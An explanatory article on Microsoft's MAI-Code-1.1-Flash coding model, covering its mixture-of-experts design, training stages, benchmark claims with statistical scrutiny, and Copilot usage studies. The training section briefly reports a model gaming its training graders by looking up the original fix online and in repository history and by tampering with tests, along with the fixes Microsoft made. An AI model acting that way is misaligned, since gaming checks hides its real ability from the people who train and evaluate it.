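# MAI-Code-1.1-Flash: accuracy, speed, image input and price of Microsoft's August 2026 coding model

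## What MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is and how it was made

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a small AI model for programming that Microsoft released on August 11, 2026. It writes, explains and repairs code inside GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Its predecessor, MAI-Code-1-Flash ("the June model"), came out ten weeks earlier. Microsoft says the new model ("the August model") writes better code than the June model, runs faster and costs about a quarter as much. It also accepts images, which the June model does not.

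On June 2, at Microsoft's Build developer conference, Microsoft AI head Suleyman (2026) announced seven in-house models, including the June model, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. The August model followed, and in October Microsoft released a version of it that people can download and run on their own PCs. Microsoft introduced the next generation at its Ignite conference on November 17, in *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The August model is now four months old and no longer the newest in its family.

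### Copilot, agents and tokens

Copilot works in code editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code), on GitHub's website and phone app, and in a command-line program, the Copilot CLI. GitHub (2026) offered the August model in all of these. Copilot also offers models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and users can either pick a model or let the Auto setting choose.

Much of what people now ask of Copilot is agentic coding, in which the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the result over many steps, rather than only suggesting the next line. Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, described this as a loop that continues until the task is done. Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer enters a discount code, and the developer reports the problem to the model in one sentence. The model searches the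 project for the tax function, opens the two files that call it, and finds that both add the tax. It deletes one call and runs the project's tests. A test for the refund page fails because that page relied on the deleted call. The model fixes the page, reruns the tests, which now pass, and writes a short summary of its changes.

A language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, did the searching and running. The harness gives the model its instructions, tools and files, and carries out its actions. When the model writes a request to run the tests, the harness runs them and pastes the output into the model's next input. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, argued that the harness is what developers actually interact with, and that "which model is smartest" is therefore only part of the question.

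Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token. Agents use many tokens because the model works from the whole record of its task at each step. In the tax example, that record grows to include every search result, file and test report. A model that needs fewer steps, or writes less at each one, saves its user time and money.

The record is also limited to 256K tokens, the August model's context length. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* estimates that this is roughly a 600-page document. Instructions, source files, command output and the model's own reasoning all have to fit within that limit.

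Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, used material up to December 2025, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026). Microsoft collected some data for later stages as late as July 2026, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), but mostly to teach skills. If a programming library changed its interface in spring 2026, it is safer to assume that the model needs the documentation in its context to use the new interface correctly.

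### 138 billion parameters, 5 billion at a time

The August model has 138 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only about 5 billion of them are active, meaning that the model uses them to process any one token. At Build, Suleyman's team said the June model has "just 5B parameters" (transcript, Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026), which is true only of its active parameters.

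MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") network, every parameter works on every token. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with a large set of small subnetworks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes this design in detail for the model of the same name, the general reasoning model from which both coding models descend. In that model, expert layers alternate with small dense ones, and each expert layer has 512 experts, of which the router picks 8. The coding model's card doesn't give these counts, but both models use about 3.6% of their parameters for each token (about 35 billion of 962 billion in MAI-Thinking-1 and 5 billion of 138 billion in MAI-Code-1.1-Flash).

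Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash therefore needs about 10 billion operations per token, compared with about 276 billion for a dense model of the same total size. The chip also fetches fewer parameters from memory for each token, and fetching is often slower than the arithmetic.

All 138 billion parameters must still stay in memory, because the router may select any of the experts for the next token. At the usual two bytes each, they fill about 276 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. This is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to run the model on their own computer than for Microsoft, which can serve many customers from one copy in a data center.

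### Training, stage by stage

Microsoft built MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from MAI-Thinking-1, which it had pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. MAI-Thinking-1 then went through mid-training, which GitHub's *The road to better completions* defines as the stage between broad pretraining and final tuning. This stage added 3.55 trillion tokens that leaned toward science, mathematics and code, and extended the context length to 256K in two steps. Microsoft took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from the end of mid-training and used it, in what the August card calls "compressed" form with 5 billion active parameters, as the starting point for the coding model. The card does not explain how Microsoft went from nearly a trillion total parameters to 138 billion.

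MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason at length only in its own training after that checkpoint. Microsoft therefore had to train the coding model's working habits separately, which it did in three further stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trained on curated examples of instructions and agentic tasks. This stage was light, and its purpose was modest: to make the model follow instructions and output formats reliably.
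2. **Synthetic tasks.** Microsoft then used about 2 million artificial agentic tasks in two steps, simpler ones first. Its own internal models generated the material, because good human-made examples are scarce at that scale. Microsoft says that it used no publicly available general-purpose model for this. Training on a rival's output, or distillation, is a common shortcut, and Microsoft makes a point of avoiding it.
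3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempted tasks in more than 150,000 environments, graders scored the attempts, and training made the better-scoring behavior more likely.

In the version Microsoft AI describes for MAI-Thinking-1, an environment is a sealed container with a description of a problem and a real code repository as it was just before someone fixed that bug. The model can read, edit and run anything in the container. When it stops, a grader runs tests that the model has not seen. The model has to pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, without breaking those that passed all along.

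To build training environments for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, of which 4.87 million met its first criteria, such as a link to a reported issue. An automated agent built a working container for 2.08 million of those, and 265,617 remained after checks on the tests and graders. Microsoft found the model searching the internet and the repository's history for the original fix, and tampering with tests. Its engineers then restricted network access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Microsoft has published no comparable account for its coding models, but they probably drew on the same process.

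Some of the training prompts came from people on Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out. Microsoft filtered identifying information out of these prompts and their context, then used them as starting points for reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers. Xu (2026) stated in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, writing about the June model, that Microsoft does not train on data from Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers.

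### Training inside Copilot's own harness

MAI-Thinking-1 learned software engineering with two general-purpose tools, one for running commands and one for replacing text in files, but Microsoft trained both coding models in the same harness that Copilot's users have. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), a model trained this way learns to handle the particular tools and systems around it, so improvements in the laboratory carry over to real work. Every harness has its own tools and its own way of reporting errors, and a model that wasn't trained with them will waste steps.

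This is plausible. Raschka, who is outside Microsoft, judged in *Components of A Coding Agent* that some training for a specific harness usually helps, and pointed to OpenAI's separate Codex variant of GPT-5.3. The advantage presumably shrinks in a different harness, so the August model's performance there may not match its performance in Copilot.

Microsoft also trained the model for what it calls adaptive solution length: short answers to simple requests, and more reasoning where a problem needs it. Neither coding model's card explains the mechanism, but the MAI-Thinking-1 report contains one that would do the job. During reinforcement learning the model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt loses some reward for its length:

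penalty = 0.25 × (share of attempts that succeed) × (length of this attempt ÷ maximum length)

For an attempt that uses half the maximum length, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.1, on an easy problem that the model solves 80% of the time. On a hard problem that it solves 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.0125. Because the penalty is eight times as large on the easy problem, the model learns to be brief there while still reasoning at length on the hard one. In use, the model has to estimate the difficulty from the request itself, and it will sometimes get it wrong.

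### What changed between June and August

Not much, if one goes by the paperwork. The training section of Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) is almost word for word the one that Microsoft published for the August model. Both have the light fine-tuning, the 2 million synthetic tasks in two steps and the 150,000 environments. The differences elsewhere are small:

| | June model | August model |
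|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 137 billion | 138 billion |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Training dates | March to May 2026 | March to August 2026 |
| Starting checkpoint | MAI-Thinking-1, mid-training | The same, "compressed" to 5 billion active parameters |
| Models it depends on | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Thinking-1 and the June model |

The word "compressed" is probably a clarification rather than a change, since the June model already had 5 billion active parameters. The extra billion parameters may handle images, but that is a guess. If the August model depends on the June model, as the last row suggests, Microsoft may have continued training the June model or used it to produce or grade training data, but the card's account of the training mentions neither.

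Microsoft also appears to have reused the June text without much revision. The August card still lists Copilot CLI support as coming later, although GitHub included the CLI on launch day. The figure of 150,000 environments may therefore not be reliable. *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), Microsoft AI's announcement of the August model, gives the number as "hundreds of thousands".

That announcement offers a partial explanation for the improvement. Developers had told Microsoft that command-line tasks and .NET, Microsoft's own programming platform, mattered to them, and the team concentrated on those. Three more months of training with that emphasis could well account for a better model. But Microsoft has published no experiment that separates the effects of new data, longer training and more environments, so the cause can only be inferred.

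### Why Microsoft builds its own coding models

Microsoft already had access to strong coding models through OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reason most often given for building more is cost. In July, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was moving some app features from its partners' models to its own, and *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) described the move as a way to cut costs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that month that software now has "real marginal cost for the first time" (quoted in ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general purpose frontier models*). Unlike a conventional program, which costs next to nothing to run again, an AI agent costs money every time it runs.

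Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, said that Microsoft's own models save 50 to 90% of the cost of graphics chips (GPUs) "in many cases". He gave figures for these savings only for image and voice models. For the June model, he reported that developers accepted more of its code and that it used fewer tokens than two rivals, but he gave no figure for GPU costs.

He also wrote that a company should be able to replace every model it uses, because any one of them could disappear through a security incident, a business or policy dispute, or geopolitics. In June he had already named "long term self-sufficiency" as the aim, along with control over the training data and models designed together with Microsoft's Maia chips.

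Owning Copilot makes a small model a reasonable bet for Microsoft. Microsoft AI argued in *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) that controlling the model, the harness and the product lets it train small models for work that used to need large ones. It had trained the June model further on spreadsheet tasks and put the result into Excel, where it runs on older and cheaper chips. In November, Suleyman told Reuters that specialized models help Microsoft cut costs while it catches up with its rivals, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft did have catching up to do, since Xu had presented the June model as a tool for simple coding tasks and left the complex ones to larger models that the company had yet to release.

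## Checking the accuracy claims against the benchmarks

Microsoft's claim that the August model writes better code than the June model rests mostly on two public benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, the new model gained one percentage point, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, it gained 11 points. That gain is probably real, but there are reasons to doubt its size.

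### How the benchmarks work

SWE-Bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. The model has to repair each one from a bug report and the project's code, as OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). As in MAI-Thinking-1's training environments, hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken, and the model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 older problems and dropping those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

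Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. Each has a written instruction, a sealed container to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The testing company Vals AI describes one task in *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), in which the model must use Yelp reviews to train a text classifier that takes up less than 150 megabytes and is at least 62% accurate on reviews held back for the test. Here too the model must pass all the tests, so a 160-megabyte classifier fails the task even if it is highly accurate.

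In May 2026, the benchmark's maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). One task's instructions specified one database language, but its tests required another. Other tasks allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution to finish, or relied on internet resources that had since changed.

### The scores Microsoft reported

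In the August model's card, Microsoft gave pass rates (the percentage of tasks solved) for its own two models and for two small models from its rivals, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| August model | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| June model | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 60.7% |

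Microsoft AI announced a "22% improvement" on Terminal-Bench. The score rose from 51.7% for the June model to 62.9% for the August model, a gain of 11.2 percentage points. The 22% is the relative gain (62.9 ÷ 51.7 = 1.217), meaning the August model solved about 22% more tasks. The relative gain on SWE-Bench Verified was 1.4%, which Microsoft AI did not advertise.

The two documents also differ on where the test took place. Microsoft AI placed the 22% gain in the Copilot CLI, while the card names a "VS Code-based harness". This may matter less than it seems, because GitHub describes Copilot's agentic harness as a shared component that powers the CLI, the Copilot app and other products, and its diagram includes VS Code. But the instructions and tools can still differ between products, and Microsoft has not published separate scores for the CLI and VS Code.

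Microsoft AI also announced a 15% improvement on .NET tasks. The announcement doesn't give the benchmark, the number of tasks or the starting score, and the card has no .NET result. If the 15% is relative, like the 22%, it could mean a rise from 20% to 23% of tasks solved or from 60% to 69%. SWE-Bench Verified can't be used to check the claim because all its problems are in Python. .NET teams have a reason to try the model, since Microsoft says it worked on .NET tasks, but they have no published number they could check.

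### Could luck explain the gains?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that someone might give a model, and another sample of the same size would produce a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the August model on SWE-Bench Verified, the pass rate p is 0.726 and the number of tasks n is 500, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The June model's is also 2.0. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squares, or about 2.8 points. Statisticians usually look for a difference of at least twice its standard error, which here is about 5.6 points. The actual difference is one point, or five more bugs fixed out of 500.

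Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so it measures accuracy much less precisely. The standard errors are 5.1 points for the August model and 5.3 for the June model, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.4. The gain of 11.2 points is therefore about one and a half standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in eight.

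This calculation slightly understates the evidence that the new model is better, because it treats the two models as if they had faced different tasks. Both faced the same 89, which allows a more precise comparison. The August model's score corresponds to 56 tasks solved and the June model's to 46. If the new model solved 15 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 5 that the old one solved, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time between equally good models. If the split was 20 to 10, the figure would be about 10%. Microsoft could settle this by publishing its results for each task, but it hasn't.

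The same model also scores differently when it repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified problems, using three models and two harnesses. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the first paper also calculated from these experiments that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

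Microsoft does not state how many runs it made, but the scores look like the results of single runs. All four Terminal-Bench figures equal a whole number of tasks out of 89 (56, 46, 44 and 54), which would happen by chance only about once in 600 times if Microsoft had averaged five runs. Microsoft would also get whole numbers if it reported the best of several runs, as GitHub did in its own study of the Copilot harness, where it ran benchmarks of fewer than 100 tasks five times. Official entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard come from five attempts at each task and carry an error margin.

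The August model leads GPT-5.4 mini by 3.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 2.2 points, or two tasks, on Terminal-Bench. Like its gains over the June model, these leads are too small to be statistically convincing. Its 13.5-point lead over Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench is stronger evidence, though still slightly less than two standard errors.

### The June model's score may be too low

The 11.2-point gain is measured from the June model's score of 51.7%, which is odd. In June, Microsoft reported 54.8% for the same model on the previous version of Terminal-Bench, so its score fell by 3.1 points even though the repairs in version 2.1 made the benchmark easier for most models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 14 pairings of a model with a harness that ran both versions. Twelve scored higher on the new one, and the average change across all 14 was a rise of 4.8 points. In Microsoft's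 own tests, Haiku 4.5 rose from 41.6% to 49.4%.

An unlucky run could easily do that. If the June model had risen by the average amount, it would have scored about 60%, and the August model would lead it by about 3 points instead of 11. This is only a guess at what a second run would show. But Microsoft says it deliberately trained the new model for command-line work, so a substantial gain would be expected. The August model is probably better at the command line than the June model, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "22% better".

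On SWE-Bench Verified, the June model has exactly the same score and average token count in both cards, so Microsoft most likely copied the June result instead of running the test again. It did retest Haiku 4.5, whose score rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. That 3.2-point rise for an unchanged model is three times the August model's gain over the June model. If improvements to Copilot's harness caused the rise, the June model might also have scored higher in a retest, and the August model's one-point gain could disappear or become a loss. If the rise was due to chance, then chance can move a score by more than the August model's gain. Microsoft states in the August card that all models ran in the same harness with the same settings, which is hard to reconcile with a copied result unless the harness had not changed since June.

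### Testing in Copilot's own harness

All of these scores come from the harness Copilot users have, and Microsoft presents this as a strength. Microsoft AI argued in June that a coding model is most useful when it performs well in the environment developers use every day. Other testers often use a harness with little more than a command line, a setup almost nobody works in. For someone choosing a model in Copilot, how well each one performs there matters most.

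Microsoft trained its models in this harness, which it says helps, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not train theirs in it. A lead in these tests may therefore reflect familiarity with Copilot's tools as well as programming skill.

Copilot does adapt to other companies' models. Kasper said that VS Code gives each model its own instructions and tools, and that the VS Code team works with the models' makers before each release. Claude models, for example, edit files with a different tool from GPT models. GitHub compared the Copilot CLI with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the same models in each, and found that differences in tasks solved were within run-to-run variation. This suggests that Copilot's harness doesn't reduce rival models' performance much. But GitHub tested four larger models, not Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 mini.

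Scores from other testers are a partial check on these two. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* reports 73.3% on SWE-Bench Verified for the older Haiku 4.5 model, above the August model's 72.6%. The 73.3% is an average of 50 trials in a simple harness, with up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 model* (2025). Terminal-Bench results are available from runs in Codex CLI and Terminus 2. Terminus 2 is the benchmark team's own harness and favors no particular company's models.

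| Model and benchmark | Source and harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-Bench Verified | Microsoft, Copilot, June | 66.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-Bench Verified | Microsoft, Copilot, August | 69.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-Bench Verified | Anthropic, simple harness | 73.3% |
| Haiku 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Microsoft, Copilot, August | 49.4% |
| Haiku 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 43.8% |
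| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Microsoft, Copilot, August | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Snorkel AI, Codex CLI | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Snorkel AI, Terminus 2 | 36.9% |

Microsoft was fairly generous to its rivals on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 both scored about 6 points higher in Copilot than Vals AI found in Terminus 2. But GPT-5.4 mini did better still in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, where it scored 66.1%, compared with 62.9% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in Copilot. So when each model runs in its maker's harness, Microsoft's model narrowly trails GPT-5.4 mini instead of narrowly leading it. The same is true against Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified.

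GPT-5.4 mini's two Terminus 2 scores are 18 points apart, although the model, harness and benchmark version are nominally the same. The most likely cause is a different reasoning setting. Microsoft says its models all ran with the same settings but doesn't say what those were, so nobody can tell whether it tested its rivals at the settings where they perform best.

Studies differ on how much the harness affects a model's score. *Harness or Model?* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 comparison of three open-source harnesses, which found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, most of them within the range of chance. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three harnesses barely changed the accuracy of two models, but a third model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified problems.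 No harness led consistently, though one beat another by 14 points with one model on a set of hard problems. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

So changing the harness often affects scores little, but occasionally affects them a great deal. Such a change could easily shift scores by more than the 2 to 3 points by which the August model leads its rivals. Those leads are therefore reasonable evidence that the model is more accurate than its rivals in Copilot, but weak evidence that it is more accurate in other harnesses.

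### Tests that Microsoft did not repeat

The June card was much longer on results. In August, Microsoft added tests of building web pages and working from images, and for general benchmarks it referred readers back to the older model's card. These are some of the scores that it has not updated:

| Benchmark | What it tests | June model | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder, more varied programming tasks | 51.2% | 35.2% |
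| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Bugs in several programming languages | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 92.5% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Biology, chemistry and physics | 84.6% | 73.2% |
| IF Bench | Following precise instructions | 75.0% | 46.1% |
| τ²-Bench | Using tools, in a telecom setting | 71.7% | 54.7% |

The most regrettable omission is SWE-Bench Pro. The June model had its largest coding lead over Haiku 4.5 on this test, at 16 points, and OpenAI recommended the test in February as a replacement for SWE-Bench Verified. It also comes closer to the complex work that Microsoft did not recommend the June model for. Three more months of training on command-line and .NET tasks could have raised the model's score, lowered it or left it unchanged. In *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.4% on SWE-Bench Pro at the highest reasoning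 setting. That is 3 points above the June model's score, but the two models were tested in different harnesses.

Microsoft's choice of rivals had already drawn criticism after the June launch, when a commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that Haiku was weaker than small open models that cost a tenth as much. Dave Citron of Microsoft's AI team replied that the lead on SWE-Bench Pro was big and that future comparisons would include more models, such as Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. In the August card, Microsoft added GPT-5.4 mini but left out both of those models. It also left out OpenAI's newer small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had compared with the June model in July using data from Copilot.

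### Doubts about SWE-Bench Verified itself

Even a clear gain on SWE-Bench Verified would have meant less in August 2026 than a year or two earlier. In February, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

Many of the tests are unfair. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, all of which the original fix dealt with, but the model reads about only one. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, a large share given that the June and August models' results differ by only five bugs.

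The other problem is contamination. The bugs and their fixes are public, and companies train on public code, so models have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the bug report and the exact fix.

OpenAI did not test Microsoft's models for this. Microsoft lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the later training data for both of its coding models. The phrase may well refer to other collections of bugs in the same format, which are normal to train on, and it doesn't show that Microsoft trained on the 500 test problems. But the card doesn't mention removing those problems, or near copies of them, from the training data. Any leak would probably have helped the June and August models about equally, so it matters more when comparing them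 with other companies' models, which may have leaks of their own.

Microsoft's own staff share some of these doubts. Kasper wrote in May that public benchmarks were no longer enough to measure the best models. She described many Terminal-Bench tasks as closer to isolated puzzles than to the work developers do in an editor, such as moving a project to a new framework or reorganizing code across many files. Her team built a private benchmark, VSC-Bench, to test that kind of work and uses it to decide which models are ready for VS Code. Microsoft has not published a VSC-Bench score for the August model, though one would probably be more useful to Copilot users than either public benchmark.

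### Independent tests and the leading models

No outside tester appears to have checked Microsoft's scores. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which ranks 76 combinations of model and harness, includes no Microsoft models, and neither does Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Vals AI has stopped running Terminal-Bench 2.1 on new models, so it is unlikely to publish a score for this one. Outsiders with a powerful enough PC have been able to run the tests themselves since October, when Microsoft released a downloadable version of the model.

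The best models score about 25 points higher than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's 62.9%. Vals AI puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, and the top entry on the official leaderboard, in Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), is 87.4%, give or take 1.8 points. The gap is too large to be noise and much larger than most harness effects. These models are also bigger and mostly more expensive, and Microsoft never claimed to match them.

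Small models are a fairer comparison, and several of them also did better than the August model, though they ran in Terminus 2 rather than Copilot. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out in June, scored 79.0%, its successor GPT-6 Luna scored 73.0%, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 76.4%. GLM 5.3 Flash matched the August model at 62.9%. The two rivals Microsoft chose are near the bottom of this group, and Anthropic has since replaced Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5.

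Terminal-Bench has also changed. Version 4.0 removed tasks that the latest models solved every time and gave agents eight hours per task so that time limits would rarely affect the result. On version 4.1, Snorkel AI lists a top score of 71.2%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 65.8%. Microsoft has not published a score for the August model on any of these later versions.

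## What use in Copilot shows

In Copilot, code survival rose 4% and return visits rose 9%. Microsoft AI presented this as the most important result of the August launch. Code survival is the share of AI-written code still in place after a set time, which benchmarks don't measure. Return visits count people who come back to use the model again. Both increases appear to be relative to the June model.

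Microsoft AI published no other details about these two figures, including the period they cover, the number of developers, how long code had to last or what counted as a return visit. It is also unclear whether the 4% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If half of the June model's code survived, the August model's share would be 52% in the first case and 54% in the second.

More importantly, Microsoft AI also did not say whether it had assigned developers to the two models at random. It may well have done so. It seems to have had the figures ready on the day GitHub began the rollout, so they probably came from an earlier test with a limited group, and companies often randomize such tests. But that is a guess, and without random assignment the gains could simply reflect who was using each model.

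### The July study of the June model

Microsoft has published much more about the June model. On July 29, Xu reported how developers had used it and four rivals in VS Code's Copilot Chat between June 2 and July 24. The rivals were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The study had five measures:

- Code survival: the percentage of AI-written code that remains after 10 minutes of active editing.
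- Commit survival: the percentage that remains when the developer commits, which means saving a set of changes to the project's history.
- Accept rate: the percentage of the model's suggestions that the developer accepts.
- Tokens per turn: the median number of tokens that the model writes in one turn, meaning one request and its response.
- Turns per commit: the median number of turns that a developer goes through before committing.

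Xu gave every result as a difference from the June model and left out the actual levels:

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Luna | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code survival | −2% | −3% | +3% | +4% |
| Commit survival | −8% | −8% | +3% | +6% |
| Accept rate | −10% | −7% | +4% | −6% |
| Tokens per turn | −10% | +7% | +67% | +94% |
| Turns per commit | +28% | +17% | +17% | +11% |

Developers kept less of the code from Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini than from the June model. They kept more of the code from Luna and Kimi, which Xu describes as larger models, but those two also wrote 67% and 94% more tokens per turn, respectively, than the June model.

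Haiku wrote about 15% more tokens per commit than the June model. It wrote 10% fewer tokens per turn, but its users needed 28% more turns to reach a commit (0.90 × 1.28 ≈ 1.15). The same calculation gives about 25% more for GPT-5.4 mini, 95% more for Luna and 115% more for Kimi. These figures are rough because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the product. They also leave out the tokens a model reads, which in agentic coding can far outnumber those it writes.

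Kimi's users accepted fewer suggestions than the June model's users did, yet more of Kimi's code survived. Perhaps Kimi's users checked suggestions more strictly before accepting them. Xu doesn't say whether a rejected suggestion counts as code that failed to survive, and the answer would change how to read all the survival figures.

If the August model's 4% gain is based on the same 10-minute measure, the model would be level with Kimi and slightly ahead of Luna, a very good result for a model with 5 billion active parameters. But this estimate combines two separate comparisons, made at different times with different developers. Microsoft has not published a direct comparison of the three models.

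### Developers who choose their own model

All the figures in that table come from people who chose the model themselves. Someone who wants to rename a variable may pick a small, cheap model, and someone with a bug that has gone unfixed for a week may pick a larger one. The small model will then look better on survival and turns per commit because its tasks were easier.

Suppose that with either of two equally good models, 90% of the code survives on small edits and 60% on large features. If small edits make up 80% of the first model's code and 50% of the second's, overall survival is 84% for the first and 75% for the second. The second model looks 11% worse, a wider gap than any in the study's two survival measures.

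Microsoft recommended the June model for simple tasks, so this bias is likely. It would make the June model look better than it is in any comparison with a model that people use for harder work. Luna and Kimi may therefore be further ahead on quality than the table shows, and they may have used some of their extra tokens because their tasks were harder.

The June model's users also differed from other models' users in their Copilot plans. GitHub (2026) first offered it to a limited set of people on individual plans. Companies got access on June 26, according to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026), and only if an administrator switched the model on, so the June model had no users on company plans for the first 24 of the study's 53 days. Companies tend to have larger codebases and stricter review, and both could lower the share of AI-written code that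 lasts until a commit.

### The test through Auto

Xu's team ran a second study to deal with this problem. It was an A/B test, in which two groups of users get different versions of a product and the company compares what they do. The test ran through Auto, so developers didn't choose which model they got. If the assignment was random, as it normally is in an A/B test, the groups should have had similar people with similar tasks, and any large difference between them should come from the model.

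| Measure, relative to the June model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Turns started by the user | −5% | No significant difference |
| Repeat use, two days | −11% | −6% |
| Repeat use, four days | −37% | −13% |
| Total tokens | +11% | +13% |

People who got the June model were more likely to come back. This is the best evidence Microsoft has published that developers like one of its coding models, although Xu gave no group sizes or error margins.

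The four-day result for Haiku is hard to interpret because Xu doesn't define the measure. If it counts everyone who returned within four days, it includes those who returned within two, and the gap for that group was only 11%. Returns on the third and fourth days would then have to be much more than 37% lower with Haiku, which seems a lot for two small models doing similar work. The measure may instead count people who used Copilot on four separate days. The two-day figure is safer to rely on.

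The token results are also hard to reconcile with the first study, in which Haiku wrote 10% fewer tokens per turn than the June model. In this study, Haiku's users took 5% fewer turns but used 11% more tokens, or about 17% more per turn. One possible reason is that "total tokens" includes what the model reads. Another is that people who chose Haiku in the first study may have given it shorter tasks. If so, random assignment changed the result, and the first study's other figures are somewhat doubtful too.

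Xu reported no survival, acceptance or commit figures from the A/B test, which did not include Luna or Kimi. The only evidence that developers keep more of the June model's code than of Haiku's still comes from people who chose their own model.

### Surviving code can still be wrong

Code survival has a big advantage over a benchmark because the person who asked for the code also judges it. A developer who deletes a function after five minutes has usually found something wrong with it, even if it would have passed a test. Survival also shows when developers change their minds after accepting code, which the accept rate misses.

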